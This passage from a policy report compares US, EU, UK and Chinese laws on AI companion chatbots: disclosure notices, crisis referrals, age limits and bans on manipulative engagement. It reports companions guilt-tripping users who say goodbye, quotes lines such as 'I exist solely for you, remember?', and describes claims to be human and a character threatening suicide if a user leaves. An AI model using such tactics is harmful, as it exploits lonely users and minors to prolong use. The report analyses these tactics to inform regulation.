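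New York acted first, with *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), and California followed with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). LexBlog gives the dates both took effect. In 2026, Washington passed HB 2225 (*Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225*) and Connecticut passed SB 5 (*An Act Concerning Online Safety*). California then added a second law, *SB 1119* (2026), which GovBuddy reproduces in full. All five laws bind the "operator", which roughly means whoever provides the companion to users in the state.

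| Law | Whom it protects | In force from | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York S3008C | All users | 5 November 2025 | Attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | 1 January 2026 | Anyone injured, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Washington HB 2225 | All users, but manipulation rules only for minors | 1 January 2027 | The state and private individuals |
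| Connecticut SB 5 | All users, but manipulation rules only for minors | 1 January 2027 (subscription rules from 1 October 2026) | Attorney general |
| California SB 1119 | Minors, and adults if the company doesn't determine ages | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Prosecutors, for up to $15,000 per child, and children who suffer harm |

### Telling users they are talking to software

New York requires companion products to notify users that they are not talking to a human at the start of an interaction (but no more than once a day) and again every three hours. Washington has a similar rule for adults but requires a notice every hour for minors. California, under SB 243, and Connecticut require a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would think they were talking to a human, so an adult in those states who downloads a product advertised as an AI companion may never get one.

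The EU's AI Act also requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The five apps that Rauh and colleagues audited already displayed a fixed notice during sign-up and at the bottom of the chat. The AI Accountability Lab expects users to get used to such a notice and ignore it. It suggests trying pop-ups triggered by long or intense use.

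A notice can correct a false belief, such as a Linky user's mistake about who wrote to her, but it does much less to counter pressure that works even on people who know the facts.

A reminder after three hours of continuous use also comes too late for most users to see it, judging by how long people spent on OpenCharacter.

Reminders might upset some users, especially isolated people who find comfort in the illusion and don't want it interrupted. None of the four longer trials of chatbot use tested reminders, so they can't show whether reminders help, do nothing or cause distress. From 2028, California's SB 1119 requires companies to test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features, but it doesn't require them to test whether reminders have any effect.

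Washington and Connecticut add a more demanding rule that also covers adults. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human or contradicting the notice. The character that recommended a Hunan restaurant, saying it had eaten there on a business trip, arguably did both. Neither state's rule makes an exception for role-play, though a user who asks her companion to play a ship's doctor presumably wants to hear about his years at sea.

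### Crisis procedures

All five laws require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, usually including a referral to a crisis line. Connecticut also covers users who threaten imminent violence, and requires "evidence-based methods" of detection. Washington makes companies publish the number of referrals they issue each year. SB 1119 requires companies to notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a helpline if a threat is credible and imminent.

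JCOTS describes a 2025 study in which researchers simulated adolescents' health crises on 25 chatbots. General assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and companion products only 22% of the time. The study is good evidence that companion companies needed to improve, but it can't show whether the laws have made them do so. Referral counts won't show that either, because they measure how often a message appeared, not whether it helped anyone.

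SB 1119 also deals with a problem Megan Garcia described to the Senate, that she could not read her son's last messages. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records in a usable form for at least three years.

### Age limits

None of the five laws bans minors from using companions. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) came close. It would have prohibited companies from offering minors a companion that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it could amount to a ban.

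SB 1119, signed in September 2026, limits children's use of companion AI. By default, a child can chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, gets no push notifications, and has a companion that doesn't carry memories from one conversation to the next. Only a parent can change these settings.

The evidence for the memory rule is mixed. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory had little effect on attachment. But in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, background notes about users allowed the chatbot to single out vulnerable ones.

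Whether rules for minors apply also depends on what a company knows about its users' ages. Washington's manipulation rules apply if the operator knows that the user is a minor or if the product is aimed at minors. This benefits developers who, like Luong, collect no data on age. Connecticut's rules would be more likely to apply to them, because they also cover operators who have "reason to believe" that a user is under 18.

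SB 1119 has a better solution, which is to require an operator either to determine users' ages, normally from a signal sent by the phone's operating system or app store, or to give every user the protections meant for children. A company therefore gains nothing by not asking users' ages. However, JCOTS warns that age checks can lead companies to collect more data about minors, and that many are easy to get around.

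California may also have accidentally created a gap in its protections for minors. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including break reminders and limits on sexual content. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it would normally take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the replacement rules.

### Bans on manipulative features

SB 243 does not ban manipulative farewells, jealousy or emotional sales pitches. In *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), Morgan Lewis warned companies in April that complying with SB 243 would not be enough in Washington or Oregon, whose laws restrict "manipulative engagement techniques". Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) calls these a new generation of chatbot laws because they extend to design and engagement.

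Washington's list of banned techniques resembles the research on companion products. With minors, operators must take reasonable measures to prevent characters from:

- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete the account
- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
- building romantic bonds, or praising the user excessively to foster attachment
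- encouraging isolation from family and friends, or secrecy towards parents
- asking for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship"

Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* confirms that the enacted law bans techniques that prolong an emotional relationship. SB 1119 has a similar list, which also includes a chatbot's claims to be conscious or capable of emotion. That addition has some experimental support. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who spent a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot became more likely to believe that AI is conscious.

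The lists match the lines tested in the farewell experiments less well. Washington clearly forbids "I exist solely for you, remember?", one of the least effective lines, but not the most effective one, the promise of one more thing, which expresses no distress or guilt. A regulator could argue that this promise falls under another item, "statements designed to discourage taking breaks", but would have to show that someone designed it for that purpose. That item might not cover a line that a reward model selected because people answered it. SB 1119 is stricter here because it covers discouraging breaks without mentioning design.

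Connecticut's list for minors includes techniques that foster emotional dependency or maximise engagement, according to Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation*. Operators need measures that "meet or exceed industry standards". This test is not demanding, because five of six audited apps sent manipulative farewells.

Adults get more help from another part of Connecticut's law, which covers all AI subscriptions. Since October 2026, a seller has had to disclose any limits on what the subscription includes, and whether the company may later remove features or reduce their quality. This addresses image generators whose limits customers discover only after paying. The rule would also have required Replika to warn subscribers that it could remove erotic role-play, though it wouldn't have stopped the company from doing so.

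### One farewell to an adult

Suppose a 40-year-old subscriber tells her companion that she is going to bed, and it answers, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

New York's law and SB 243 allow the character to plead with her, since it doesn't claim to be human and nobody has mentioned suicide. The manipulation rules in Washington and Connecticut don't apply because she is an adult. From July 2027, SB 1119 would require the company to take reasonable measures against such replies only if it chose not to determine its users' ages.

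The result may differ if the character writes, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself", as one did to a woman in Chen and Hiniker's study. SB 243 requires a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide content for users of any age, while New York's rule covers only suicidal thoughts that the user expresses.

The EU has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour, but only if they cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Twenty minutes of lost sleep would be very unlikely to qualify, but the ban might apply if a company kept pleading with someone who was becoming seriously ill from lack of sleep. Another ban covers exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation, though it is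 unclear whether loneliness counts.

The planned Digital Fairness Act could close this gap. The AI Accountability Lab expects it to cover dark patterns and addictive design. As of July 2026, the European Commission had not yet presented the proposal, but the lab expected it to do so later that summer.

The UK's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, mainly regulates search engines and services where users share content with each other. An app with a catalogue of user-written characters may fall under it, while a one-to-one companion app can fall outside it. The Act's main duties concern illegal content and content that harms children, so pleading with an adult user would probably be legal on both kinds of app.

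The first draft of China's rules on human-like AI services, from December 2025, contained the most direct ban on obstructing users who want to leave. The ban would have applied to companies that offer emotional companionship, which would also have had to provide an easy way to exit. It made no exception for adults. If the final rules keep this wording, farewell messages that obstruct users from leaving will be illegal in China.

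The US Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. JCOTS lists four relevant bills, of which only the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act had passed the House. It would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and to give minors crisis resources and break reminders. The GUARD Act, which would bar minors from AI companions, had only been introduced. Neither bill would forbid manipulative messages when a user says goodbye. The SAFE BOTs Act could weaken protection, because it would block state laws on the matters it covers. Courts would have to decide whether those matters include Washington's ban on simulated guilt.

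### Proposals that would change the incentives

JCOTS suggests requiring a "friction-free exit" for all users, which would ban manipulative designs that make leaving a chat or deleting an account harder than staying. The ban would forbid the farewell to the 40-year-old and might cover the promise of one more thing. A regulator could test compliance by repeating the farewell audit, without having to prove intent.

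Limits on what companies can charge for would address their financial motive for manipulative design. The existing bans on purchases "framed as necessary" restrict how a character may sell things to minors, but not what the company charges for. Replika could still place the avatar behind its payment screen. A stricter law could ban sales pitches by characters, or charges per message and per minute. Banning these charges would remove one reason to prolong conversations, but companies would still have an incentive to discourage cancellation.

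Audits could reveal what companies measure. SB 1119 requires an independent child safety audit by 2029 and every two years after that. But companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, and all the companion apps that Appfigures tracked in 2025 together earned far less than that. The first audits will therefore cover large companies such as Meta but almost none of the companies that specialize in companion apps. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit.

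A duty of loyalty would be broader, obliging a company to put the user's interests ahead of its own when the two conflict, as a trustee must. One rule could cover the reward model, the paywall and the farewell messages. But courts would have to decide whether a companion's jealousy is good for a user who enjoys it, which is harder than deciding whether he could log off. California considered a weaker duty, to ensure that companions pose no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. The successive digests of SB 1119 published by CalMatters (2026) include this duty and punitive damages, but the final law has neither.

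Personal liability would give executives a reason to ask questions. New York and Connecticut include a business's "beneficial owner" in their definitions of an operator, which might allow a case against a founder or investor. But the wording can also be read to cover only owners who provide or operate the companion. Under SB 1119, the lead auditor signs the report under penalty of perjury, but the company officer who vouches for the summary sent to the attorney general doesn't face that penalty. Extending it to the officer would be a small change and would give at least one executive a reason to read the report carefully.

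### Objections

One objection is that adults should be free to choose a clingy companion. The privacy association IAPP remarks in *A view from DC* that chatbot bills "seek to regulate loneliness" and to define a healthy synthetic relationship. The objection is a good argument against banning jealous characters for adults, but a weak one against requiring the app to accept a goodbye, because a user who says she is leaving has already made her choice. JCOTS proposes restrictive defaults that users can change, which would let an adult switch on romance or follow-up questions.

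Free speech is a more serious obstacle in the United States. JCOTS notes that users' right to listen could limit how states may regulate chatbot design. Limits on notifications, session length and charges seem legally safer than lists of things a character may not write. States have more freedom to protect minors than adults, so extending Washington's list to adults would invite a stronger legal challenge.

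Vague wording makes both problems worse. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that Connecticut doesn't fully define "inappropriate emotional dependence". California bans flattery "disproportionate to the context", which a court could read in many ways. A cautious company might make its characters cold to everyone, and a careless one might assume that nobody could prove a violation. The ban on guilt trips when a user leaves is much clearer, because it specifies the behaviour and when it occurs.

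Strict rules may also send users to apps that ignore them. Virginia's proposed SB 796 would have applied only to operators with at least 500,000 monthly users, which would have exempted OpenCharacter and Seewa. But covering every operator is expensive for small companies. The California Assembly's analysis, *AB 2023*, records a complaint that SB 1119's twin bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups, while a children's advocacy institute thought the bill was too weak.

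A law that covers companies of any size still has to be enforced. JCOTS warns that attorneys general are often short of resources, and private lawsuits work best against companies with money. Seewa's monthly income is less than an American lawyer's hourly fee.
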